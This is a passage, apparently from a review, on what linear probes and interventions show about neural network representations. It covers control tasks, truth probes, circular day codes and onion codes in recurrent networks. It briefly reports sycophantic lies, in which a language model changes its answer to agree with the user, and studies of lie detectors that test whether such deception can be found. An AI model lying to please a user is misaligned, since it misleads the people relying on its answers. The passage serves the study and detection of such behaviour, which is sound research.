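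Braun and colleagues used one linear network's hidden activations to predict another's, and found that success depended more on the type of solution each network had than on whether the two computed the same function. Solutions that preserved details irrelevant to the task predicted other networks well because their activations contained more information. Two networks that computed different functions could therefore still produce a high score.

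### Differences within a category

A network can label every dog as "dog" whether or not its hidden layer distinguishes poodles from terriers. This matters in transfer learning, when someone reuses a trained hidden layer for a new task by fitting a new readout. If the new task is to name breeds, the hidden layer must have kept some differences between breeds, which the linear separability of dogs from other animals doesn't guarantee.

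In full neural collapse, every dog in the training set lands on the same point, so no readout of that layer can tell the breeds apart. Braun and colleagues' formulas imply something similar for task-specific solutions in linear networks. The hidden point for a training input contains no more information than the output, so if the network gives exactly the same output for every dog, all the dogs share one hidden point. A solution that is less resistant to noise in its weights may keep the breeds apart, so the most robust solution for the original task can be the worst one for a finer task.

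Compression short of full collapse is less damaging. If a layer shrinks the differences between dogs to a hundredth of their former size but otherwise preserves them, breeds that were linearly separable remain so, though the new readout needs weights a hundred times larger. Noise can hide such small differences, and limited training data can make the right weights hard to find. Compact classes therefore do not by themselves show that transfer to finer categories will fail.

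In Townsend's colour networks trained only on hue, distances within a hue were moderately correlated from one network to another (0.60 and 0.66). Chips of the same hue differ in lightness and saturation, so the hidden layers probably kept some information about one or both. A direct test would be to freeze a hue network and fit a new readout for lightness. The small face networks had low within-category correlations, but they may still have kept such detail, each in a different arrangement.

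In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how much of its own input each layer preserves in nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They used each layer's output to fit a linear decoder that reconstructs the small input patches the layer's filters read. The score, R², is the share of the variation in the patches that the decoder recovers.

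In seven of the nine networks, the decoder recovered nearly all the variation at the first layer whose filters cover more than one position, but only 10% to 40% at the last such layer. In the other two networks, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, it recovered 66% and 79% at the last such layer.

Late layers thus often discard much of their input, but what they discard need not be differences within a class. Spiridonov and colleagues found that recovery depended more consistently on how much a layer compressed its input than on the layer's depth. In ResNet50, depth was not a significant predictor. The effect of training, measured as the gap between trained and random weights, also varied from network to network.

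The score also underestimates what a more powerful decoder could recover. In ResNet50, connections that bypass a layer can carry details forward even if the layer discards them. To track differences within a class, researchers could train networks on broad categories such as "dog" and fit readouts for breeds at every layer. Comparing the results with those from an untrained network would show how much of this detail was lost in training. If they also varied how tightly training compressed the classes, they could measure directly how class separation affects transfer.

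### Generalisation to a new condition

Cross-condition generalisation tests the arrangement of points in a way that plain separability does not. A researcher fits a linear classifier to the categories under some conditions, such as animals and vehicles photographed by day, and tests it under others, such as the same categories photographed at night. In an ordinary held-out test, the training set would include both day and night pictures.

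Here are four possible hidden layers, each with one point per kind of picture. The classifier places its boundary halfway between the two daytime points, at right angles to the line joining them.

| Hidden layer | Animal, day | Vehicle, day | Animal, night | Vehicle, night | Accuracy at night | Separable labellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 100% | 14 of 16 |
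| Crossed | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 3) | (0, −1) | 0% | 14 of 16 |
| One unit per item | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | Undecided | 16 of 16 |
| Collapsed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 4 of 16 |

A hyperplane can separate animals from vehicles in each of these layers. In the crossed layer, the line 3·h1 − h2 = 0.5 separates them, but the boundary fitted to the daytime pictures alone is h1 = 0.5, which puts both night pictures on the wrong side. In the parallel layer, the daytime boundary also classifies the night pictures correctly, because the step from animal to vehicle has the same direction by day and by night. In the layer with one unit per item, both night pictures lie exactly on the daytime boundary, so it assigns them to neither category.

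The last column shows how many of the sixteen ways of labelling the four pictures a linear readout could produce. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, call this capacity "flexibility" and describe a trade-off between it and generalisation. Random patterns of activity allow many labellings but generalise poorly. A layer that keeps only the information needed for one task generalises well but is of little use for others. Layers that encode each property along its own direction, as the parallel layer does, fall between these extremes. They generalise well, and a linear readout can still separate day from night.

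The parallel and crossed layers allow the same number of labellings, so counting them cannot replace the test on new conditions. Searching for category clusters would not reveal what makes the parallel layer useful either, because an animal by day is as close to a vehicle by day as it is to an animal at night.

Success on the test has more than one possible explanation. The inputs may already have had a parallel arrangement, so a researcher should run the same test on the raw inputs and on an untrained network. The classifier may also rely on an accidental feature, such as a pixel that marks the class by day and by night. When a layer fails the test, the network may still classify correctly because it may have learned from both conditions. In the crossed layer, for example, a readout trained on day and night pictures could still classify all four correctly.

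## Whether a separable category is one the network uses

The readout's hyperplanes in the last hidden layer determine a network's answers. Training a linear probe on an earlier layer, or for a category the network never has to output, also produces a hyperplane, but the network may not use it.

Suppose a network labels photographs as cats or dogs, and its last hidden layer has two units. The first activation, h1, is 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and the second, h2, is 1 for outdoor photographs and 0 for indoor ones. The readout outputs "cat" when h1 is above 0.5. A probe that tests whether h2 is above 0.5 identifies every outdoor photograph, but changing h2 has no effect on the network's output.

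Let u be a direction of length 1 in the last hidden layer. Moving a point a distance α along u changes an output unit's sum, w·h + b, by α(w·u). If w and u are at right angles, w·u is 0 and the move does not affect that unit. In earlier layers there is no single w to compare with u, because activation functions come between the layer and the output, so researchers have to test experimentally whether the direction matters.

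Many researchers hold that networks represent features of their inputs as directions in activation space, a claim known as the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out that the main theoretical arguments for it in language models also cover only the last layer, which feeds the output directly.

A probe and the readout can give different answers. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares them on questions about which of two events causes the other, and argues that language models can encode the right direction of causation even when their yes-or-no answers don't express it.

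Probe results also depend on which categories the researcher chooses. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were right only 62% to 75% of the time, but probes for whether it belonged to the current player or the opponent reached 99%. A researcher who tested only for black and white could have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board.

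### Control tasks and selectivity

Alain and Bengio used probes to predict the category that the network had to output. Language researchers often probe for categories that the network isn't trained to output, such as parts of speech. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether such probes reveal what a network has learned or learn the task themselves. If a word can be identified from the activations, a probe can memorise that "table" is usually a noun and "quickly" an adverb, even if the network doesn't distinguish nouns from adverbs.

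Their remedy is a control task, in which the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that it keeps wherever it appears. The network cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising words and memorising their tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an early language model that produces a list of activations for each word in a sentence. The probes used these activations to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had.

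| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, with weights limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on parts of speech and by 21.6 points on random tags. Its slight advantage on parts of speech could easily come from memorisation. The linear probe also memorised a lot, as expected in a space with so many dimensions.

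Selectivity can change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a web article on the same work, suggests that the first layer may make each word's identity easier to access. It also reports that a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.1% on a baseline without trained contextual layers and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was 10.8 points higher for the trained layer, although accuracy alone would suggest that training had added nothing.

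Critics have questioned the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that it always gives "love" the same tag, whereas in English the word can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise each word's tag, unlike in the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. A high score on random tags may come partly from the layer, which may make word identity easy to read.

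A control also has to account for any shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well using position alone. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers chosen for the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

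A probe can be highly selective while detecting something that only accompanies the target property, so the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that a layer encodes the property itself. High selectivity also does not show that the network uses the property. The outdoor-photograph probe could be perfectly selective even though the readout ignores h2.

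Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, compared selectivity with a measure more closely related to whether the model uses a category. For each activation, they calculated the gradient of the model's next-token prediction error, which shows how small changes to the activation would affect that error. They then measured what share of the gradient's squared length lay in the directions a probe had identified. In a 1,000-dimensional layer, a random direction would receive 0.1% on average, so a direction that received 0.8% would score log2(0.8/0.1) = 3. They subtracted a control probe's score from this score.

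Researchers followed 12 linguistic properties through the training of two language models. For several properties, selectivity rose and stayed high, while the error's sensitivity peaked early and then declined. A property can therefore remain readable after the model's predictions have become less sensitive to it. But the sensitivity measure describes only very small changes to the activations, so it cannot replace an experiment that makes larger ones.

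### Removing or shifting a probed direction

*Language Unalignability* (2026) gives the usual criterion that a representation is responsible for a behaviour only if intervening on it changes that behaviour. It also proposes subtracting the size of the intervention's effect from the probe's accuracy above chance, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A category with an above-chance score of 0.9 and an effect of 0.05 would have a difference of 0.85, meaning it is easy to read but has little influence on the behaviour tested.

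Two interventions are common. For a direction u of length 1, a researcher can remove the activation's component along u or add a fixed amount to it:

removal: h′ = h − (h·u)u

shift: h′ = h + αu

The rest of the network then runs as usual from h′.

Removal can miss a category that the network uses if another copy of it remains. Suppose h1 and h2 are both 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and the next unit turns on when h1 + h2 is above 0.5. Removing h1 leaves the sum at 1 for cats, so the answer stays the same. Real models can have many such copies. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found five perpendicular directions in a language model, each of which separated true from false statements well in many domains.

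Removal can also overstate how much the network uses a probed direction. If the next unit depends on h1 alone, a probe may still weight h1 and h2 equally, because both identify cats. Removing the probe's direction moves (1, 1) to (0, 0), which changes the answer even though h2 has no effect on it.

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes identified the relations almost perfectly. The researchers report that adding the direction for a chosen relation to the model's activations led it to name that relation, and they conclude that the model uses these directions for its predictions. The test shows that the directions influence the output, but a shift that only made the word "above" more likely would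 also pass, even if the model's other answers about the objects did not change.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe direction for truth, in the language model Gemma 2 9B, that was already known to affect the model's behaviour. They used a sparse autoencoder to express each activation as a sum of learned feature directions, only a few of them active at once. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists, though about two would be expected by chance.

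Removing 16 features that were high in both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing an equal number of features that were high only in the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removal had not simply broken it.

Tiwari and colleagues had selected the shared features partly for their influence on the answer, so these features were bound to have an advantage. The gap was also smaller when they ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half (12.2% for shared features against 8.5% for probe-only ones). Still, the experiment shows that a probe's largest weights are a poor guide to what the model relies on. One reason is that a feature can align closely with the probe but rarely be active. Features chosen by both alignment and activity changed 17.6%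 of the answers, compared with 6.1% for those chosen by alignment alone.

### Probes for three modes of reasoning

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, asked whether Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer language model, has separate internal states for deduction (drawing a necessary conclusion from rules), induction (generalising from examples) and abduction (choosing the best explanation for some evidence). Their probes were perfectly accurate, but their intervention showed no effect.

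The 250 questions for each mode of reasoning came from an existing test: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction. At layer 32, linear probes identified the mode with 100% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the three modes) on questions left out of their training. The layer's 5,120 dimensions alone therefore cannot explain the score, and the probes had found a real difference.

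The probe may have detected a difference other than the type of reasoning. Every deductive question came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI, so a probe for a question's source had the same labels as a probe for its mode, and it also scored 100%. The abductive questions had two possible answers, while the others had four. When Sahoo and colleagues left out the abductive questions, the probe was still nearly perfect, so the number of options was not the only clue. The datasets also differed in vocabulary and subject.

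Sahoo and colleagues next tried to remove the effect of format. They used linear regression to predict each activation from the question's source, its number of options and the length of the model's response, and subtracted the prediction. Probe accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

The experiment can't show that distinct reasoning modes are absent, because removing the differences between sources also removes any difference between modes. Suppose the activations in some direction are 4 and 6 for deductive questions and 0 and 2 for inductive ones. Subtracting each source's average leaves −1 and 1 in both groups, whether the original gap came from wording or from reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may remove a genuine signal, and suggest repeating it without the source labels. The experiment does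 show that perfect separation was not evidence of distinct reasoning modes in this design.

In another of their checks, a classifier given only the number of options reportedly scored 33.3%. This is puzzling because a rule that predicts "abductive" for two options and "deductive" for four would have a balanced accuracy of 67%.

The intervention used questions that the model had answered wrongly. Sahoo and colleagues added to its layer-32 activations a vector that pointed from the average for one mode to the average for another. The model then got 40.0% of the questions right, against an average of 31.7% with 20 random directions of the same length. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the targeted one, which gives

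p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) ≈ 0.286

Pushing in the targeted direction was therefore not significantly better than pushing in a random one. But the test used at most 15 questions, so only a very large effect would have been detectable. With 15 questions, 40.0% is six correct answers and 31.7% is just under five.

Sahoo and colleagues also compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of each mode. The closest description was that of the intended mode in 42.5% of cases, which they take as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way across modes. That inference depends on how well the descriptions capture each mode.

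A better experiment would vary mode and format independently. Researchers could write deductive, inductive and abductive questions about the same passages, all with four options. They could then train the probe on one set of passages and subjects and test it on another. If the probe still identified the mode, steering the network along the probe's direction on several hundred questions would be a fair test of whether the network uses that direction.

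### Truth probes on new datasets

The same problem applies to probes for truthfulness, since true and false statements in a training set usually differ in other ways too. A probe that detects truth itself should also work on datasets without those differences.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear probes to predict whether a language model's own answers were correct. Their seven question sets included general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Probes transferred well among the general-knowledge sets but mostly failed to transfer elsewhere. Training on six sets did not solve the problem of poor transfer to the seventh. The weight vectors of most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle.

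In other studies, probes transferred well between datasets. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, than probes trained on MMLU itself. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also found good transfer, but not every model it tested showed a linear relationship between truth and output.

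Ying and colleagues help explain the disagreement. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on any of five types of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the other four. They almost entirely failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. Yet one probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so a direction that worked everywhere existed even though training on one domain did not find it.

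This is consistent with Azizian and colleagues' failure with mixed training, because they left the target dataset out of the mixture, while Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples from every domain. Azizian and colleagues' test is the relevant one for detecting a new kind of lie.

Ying and colleagues also show that ordinary cosine similarity can make probes look more different than they are. Take the weight vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3), whose cosine similarity is −0.8. If the activations have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, the second weights hardly affect the probes' scores. Weighting each axis by its variance gives

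(1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09) ≈ 0.83

so the two probes in fact rank inputs in similar ways. This weighted similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer between Ying and colleagues' datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary kind. It explains transfer failures better but doesn't make them disappear.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested what truth probes read instead of truth. They evaluated eight existing probes on datasets where truth went against a likely substitute. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put its answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the false one, "[11]", obeys it. A probe that reads obedience will get these cases backwards. Two other datasets made the false answer more likely than the true one, or had the model play a character who believed something false. Every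 one of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests.

Von Klinski and colleagues then expanded the training data to include answers that conflicted with instructions, and a new linear probe trained on it passed all three. The old probes therefore failed because of their training data, not because truth was linearly unreadable. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends testing probes on cases where the possible targets conflict.

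Transfer across domains still doesn't show that the network uses a direction. In a smaller Llama model, Ying and colleagues shifted activations along truth directions and measured the effect on 1,024 factual questions. On average, directions specific to one domain raised the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers by 0.05, which makes the ratio about 5% larger. The general direction, which identified truth most widely, lowered the log by 0.07, which makes the ratio about 7% smaller. Ying and colleagues caution that the questions concern factual knowledge, which may favour the domain-specific directions, and that all the effects were modest.

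### What probes can establish

*Designing and Interpreting Probes* defends probing as a test of the modest claim that a layer has features a simple kind of classifier can use to predict a property in new examples better than a baseline does. Further controls and interventions support stronger claims, such as that the network has learned the property to do its task.

| Result | Claim it supports |
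|---|---|
| A linear probe is accurate on new inputs | The layer linearly encodes the category or something that accompanies it |
| The probe does much worse on a control task | Memorised labels do not account for its accuracy |
| The probe does much worse on an untrained network | Training made the category easier to read |
| The probe succeeds where the category and its likely substitutes disagree | It reads the category and not one of those substitutes |
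| Shifting the direction changes the output as predicted, and random shifts do not | The output depends on that direction in the cases tested |

For some purposes, the earlier rows are enough. A probe that flags false answers can be useful even if the model never uses the direction the probe reads, as long as the probe works on the kinds of answers it will be used on. However, a later change to the model could break the link between that direction and truth without visibly changing the model's behaviour.

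If no linear probe can separate a category in the last hidden layer, a linear readout cannot accurately identify that category either. A failed probe in an earlier layer is weaker evidence, because later layers may still make the category linearly separable.

To show that a network uses a separable category, a researcher could exchange the relevant part of two activations. *Causal Tongue-Tie* includes an intervention of this kind. If h comes from one input and h* from another, the exchange is

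h′ = h + (h*·u − h·u)u

This gives h the same position along u as h* without changing anything at right angles to u. Unlike a large fixed shift, it uses a value that a real input has produced.

In the spatial example, h could come from "The cup is above the table" and h* from "The cup is below the table". After the exchange, a model that uses the relation should output that the cup is closer to the floor than the table is, and that something falling from the table could land on the cup. Its answers about the cup's colour should not change. Exchanges along random directions, or along equally readable directions for irrelevant properties, should not have this effect. Removing every linearly readable copy of the relation should also reduce the model's accuracy on the spatial questions to chance without changing its other answers.

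Such a pattern would be strong evidence that the model uses the relation, because a direction that only made the word "below" more likely would not produce the right answers to questions that call for other words. The evidence would apply only to the kinds of question tested, since the model might answer other spatial questions in a different way.

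## Structure that a single hyperplane does not find

When a linear probe fails to find a category in an earlier layer, the layer may not encode the category, or it may encode it in a form that a later nonlinear layer can use. XOR is the simplest example of the second case, because its two classes become linearly separable only after a hidden layer.

A failed linear test cannot distinguish information that a model lacks from information that it stores in another way. A survey by Lee and colleagues cites a study of two language models that found linear representations for relations whose members often appear together in text, such as country and capital, but none for rarer pairings such as company and chief executive. Either possibility could explain the result for the rarer pairings.

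Lee and colleagues also distinguish two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The strong version is that every feature a network uses is represented as a direction, so one clear counterexample would refute it. The weak version is that some features are represented this way, which is much harder to refute.

### Days of the week on a circle

A linear probe can also succeed and still miss structure. Suppose a layer places the days of the week at equal steps around a circle, with day k (0 for Monday, 6 for Sunday) at

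(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

A straight line can separate any one day's point on the circle from the other six, so the days are one-versus-rest separable. This would still be true if the days were arranged around the circle in a scrambled order. Training a successful probe for each of the seven days therefore does not reveal their order.

The order of the days affects only which groups a line can separate. A line can separate the weekend from the other days because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours, but no line in this plane can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, because they are not consecutive. Of the 128 ways to sort the seven days into two labelled groups, 44 are separable. Two of these put every day in one group, and the other 42 have a run of consecutive days on each side of the line.

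A single direction cannot represent the weekly cycle either, because it places the days on a line with two ends. Tuesday and Sunday, for example, both have a first coordinate of about 0.62 and differ only in the second.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles like this for days of the week and months in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation of the axes splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts of a feature for places, but the two coordinates of a point on a unit circle are dependent because their squares add up to 1, so knowing one restricts the other.

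To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is". They found a plane in which the activations for the named day formed a circle, moved the activation to another day's point on the circle, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation. They also tried points across the plane in Mistral and found that the answer depended on the point's angle.

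A model can represent days and months in a circle and still answer most of these questions incorrectly. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days and 10 of the 144 about months, while Mistral correctly answered 31 and 125.

Engels and colleagues accept that a circle is linear in one sense, because it lies in a plane and a linear map with two outputs can recover both coordinates. Their results are evidence against the stricter claim that every feature has a single direction.

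### Whether the model calculates with the circle

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "three days after Wednesday" by adding numbers, rather than by turning three steps around the circle. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February.

The addition happens at layer 18, in the activation for the last token of the question. When the researchers swapped in the month or the number of months from another question just before that layer's main nonlinear step, the answer changed accordingly more than 95% of the time. Just after the step, swapping the month worked far less often, but swapping the answer worked. But the answers did not reliably form a circle until layers 22 to 25.

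Feucht and colleagues also moved activations between tasks. When they put the activation for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they put activations from month questions into addition problems, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. An activation that already stood for February could not have produced 14, because 2 and 14 both correspond to February.

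The sums have circular structure too, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On a circle of period 10, 14 lies at the same point as 4, whereas on a circle of months it would lie at the same point as 2. A researcher who looked only for a circle of months would therefore have missed the geometry that the calculation depends on. Steering the model along these number circles worked, but it required enlarging the circles tenfold, which suggests that later layers also respond to other things.

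These findings are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who changed the day at its own token, before the model combined it with the number. The circle can help to identify the day in the question even if the addition takes place elsewhere.

Researchers also dispute whether the points between neighbouring days have a meaning. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" shifted the activation towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along a curve fitted through a model's activations match distances between the outputs they produce, which would give every point on the curve a meaning.

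Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this by moving activations in equal steps around the circle of days in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Activations in later layers and the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Earlier researchers had seen smooth changes when they moved activations in layers close to the output, where a shift affects the score for each word fairly directly.

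Clock times shifted the activations around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size to those from clock times. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction off the circle made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

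For sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations moved towards the centre but stayed lined up with one of the two days, so they did not fill the gaps either.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days are seven separate states that happen to form a circle. These states fit Shea's clusters well, and seven linear probes would miss less of what the model uses than the circle suggests. But the names of the days are separate words, and the scores for those words account for part of the pattern. A concept that varies continuously, such as colour, might give a different result.

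### Sequences stored by magnitude

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) give a stronger counterexample in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent networks, whose gates control how much of each new input enters the hidden layer, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols from a set of 30. After the last symbol, the network has to represent the whole sequence as a single point in the hidden layer's space.

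The smallest networks used the same directions for every position in the sequence, rather than separate directions for each, and distinguished the positions by size. For example, if symbol a is (1, 0), symbol b is (0, 1), and the network adds the second symbol at a tenth of the size of the first, then ab is (1, 0.1) and ba is (0.1, 1).

| Sequence | Hidden point |
|---|---|
| bb | (0, 1.1) |
| ba | (0.1, 1) |
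| ab | (1, 0.1) |
| aa | (1.1, 0) |

The first symbol is a whenever h1 is above 0.5, so a single hyperplane can identify it. The second symbol is not linearly separable, because all four points lie on one straight line and the symbol alternates between b and a along it. Separating the two would take three cuts, and a hyperplane can cut the line only once.

The network can still recover both symbols because it produces them in order. After it outputs a, it subtracts (1, 0), which leaves (0, 0.1) for ab and (0.1, 0) for aa. The larger coordinate then identifies the second symbol. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations because the network peels off one layer at a time.

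To find out which code each network used, the researchers tried to change one symbol in the stored sequence and checked whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. One method exchanged a set of directions reserved for a single position, and another exchanged a set reserved for a pair of neighbouring symbols. The third subtracted the old symbol and added the new one, scaling both for the position.

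| Hidden units | Separate directions for each position | Separate directions for each pair | Same directions at different sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

All the networks repeated at least 95% of new sequences correctly, so the zeros reflect a wrong assumption about the code, not a failure to store the sequence. In the networks with 64 units, both a linear and a nonlinear probe failed to decode the whole sequence at once, but a probe that removed one symbol at a time succeeded almost perfectly. A nonlinear probe can therefore miss a nonlinear code.

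The right-hand column also shows that a successful intervention does not necessarily identify a unique code. Editing by size worked in the largest networks, even though they had separate directions for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest this is because every network starts with its gates open and closes them in order as the sequence goes on, and editing by size can imitate that pattern closely enough.

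This refutes the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis for small recurrent networks, but it is much weaker evidence about language models. The onion code suits a list that the network recalls in a fixed order, and it was no longer the main solution when the networks had more room. Csordás and colleagues think large models may face a similar shortage of space because they have to store so many features, but did not test this.

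### Distances in a syntax tree

Grammar provides another case where researchers have claimed that a linear probe misses something. A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning's structural probe looks for a matrix B that makes distances between activations match distances in the tree:

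d(i, j) = |B·h_i − B·h_j|

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced this distance with one based on a radial-basis function, or RBF:

d(i, j)² = 2 − 2·exp(−|B·h_i − B·h_j|² / 2σ²)

The new probe has the same number of parameters as the old one. The researchers tested both on multilingual BERT, a language model, and measured the percentage of links in the tree that each recovered.

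| Language | Linear probe | RBF probe |
|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| English | 58.0% | 62.8% |
| Finnish | 59.9% | 63.1% |
| Korean | 68.6% | 71.9% |
| Tamil | 48.5% | 57.0% |
| Turkish | 58.9% | 61.7% |

The improvement was statistically significant in all six languages, while two other nonlinear functions brought no consistent gain. *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (Pal and Pawar, 2024) again found an RBF probe more effective on BERT. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly. They point out that the RBF resembles the formula BERT uses to compute attention weights between words.

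However, the conclusion does not follow from the scores. The RBF changes the sizes of the distances but not their order. With σ = 1, for example, linear distances of 1, 2 and 4 give squared RBF distances of about 0.79, 1.73 and 2.00. The tree-building method joins the closest words first, so it depends only on the order. The matrix B from the trained RBF probe would therefore give the same tree with ordinary distances.

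The gain must therefore come from a better B found in training. White and colleagues note that the RBF distance levels off for words that are far apart, so training concentrates on nearby words, which matter most for recovering links. When they instead measured how well the probes ranked all the distances in a sentence, the RBF probe was the best of the four in only two languages.

### Conjunctions and intersecting regions

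Some categories are combinations of others. A network that describes scenes may have to represent a red square, a red circle, a blue square and so on. With ten colours and ten shapes, a separate region for each combination would mean 100 regions. Wiles and Ollila (1992), in *Intersecting regions*, trained networks on a task that required them to bind features in a visual scene. They found that the networks represented conjunctions of features by the intersections of neighbouring regions in the hidden layer's space. Ten colour regions and ten shape regions would then be enough for all 100 combinations, if every colour region overlapped every shape region.

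One hyperplane can fail to isolate the intersection of two features even when each feature is linearly separable. Suppose an object is red when h1 is above 0.5 and square when h2 is above 0.5. The points (3, 0.4) and (0.4, 3) are not red squares, but their midpoint, (1.7, 1.7), is. If the layer contains objects at all three points, no line separates the red squares from everything else. A researcher who probed only for red squares would see the linear probe fail, even though probes for "red" and "square" would both succeed.

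### The polytope lens

Regions also matter for how a network processes its activations. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that a ReLU unit is either on or off. The boundary between these two states is a hyperplane in the unit's input space, so many units together divide that space into many polytopes. Within one polytope the same units stay on, so the network applies a single affine map (a linear map plus a constant) from there to the output.

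In the ReLU network for XOR, both hidden units depend on the sum of the inputs, s, and the output unit computes h1 − 2·h2 before adding its bias.

| Sum of inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | h1 − 2·h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | off | off | 0 |
| Between 0 and 1 | on | off | s |
| Above 1 | on | on | 2 − s |

The input space has three polytopes, each with its own map. The network answers category 1 when the input sum s is between 0.5 and 1.5, so this decision region covers parts of two polytopes. Inputs with sums of 0.8 and 1.2 go through different maps but get the same answer, while inputs with sums of 0.2 and 0.8 go through the same map but get different answers. Azhar's polytopes, by contrast, match the readout's decision regions.

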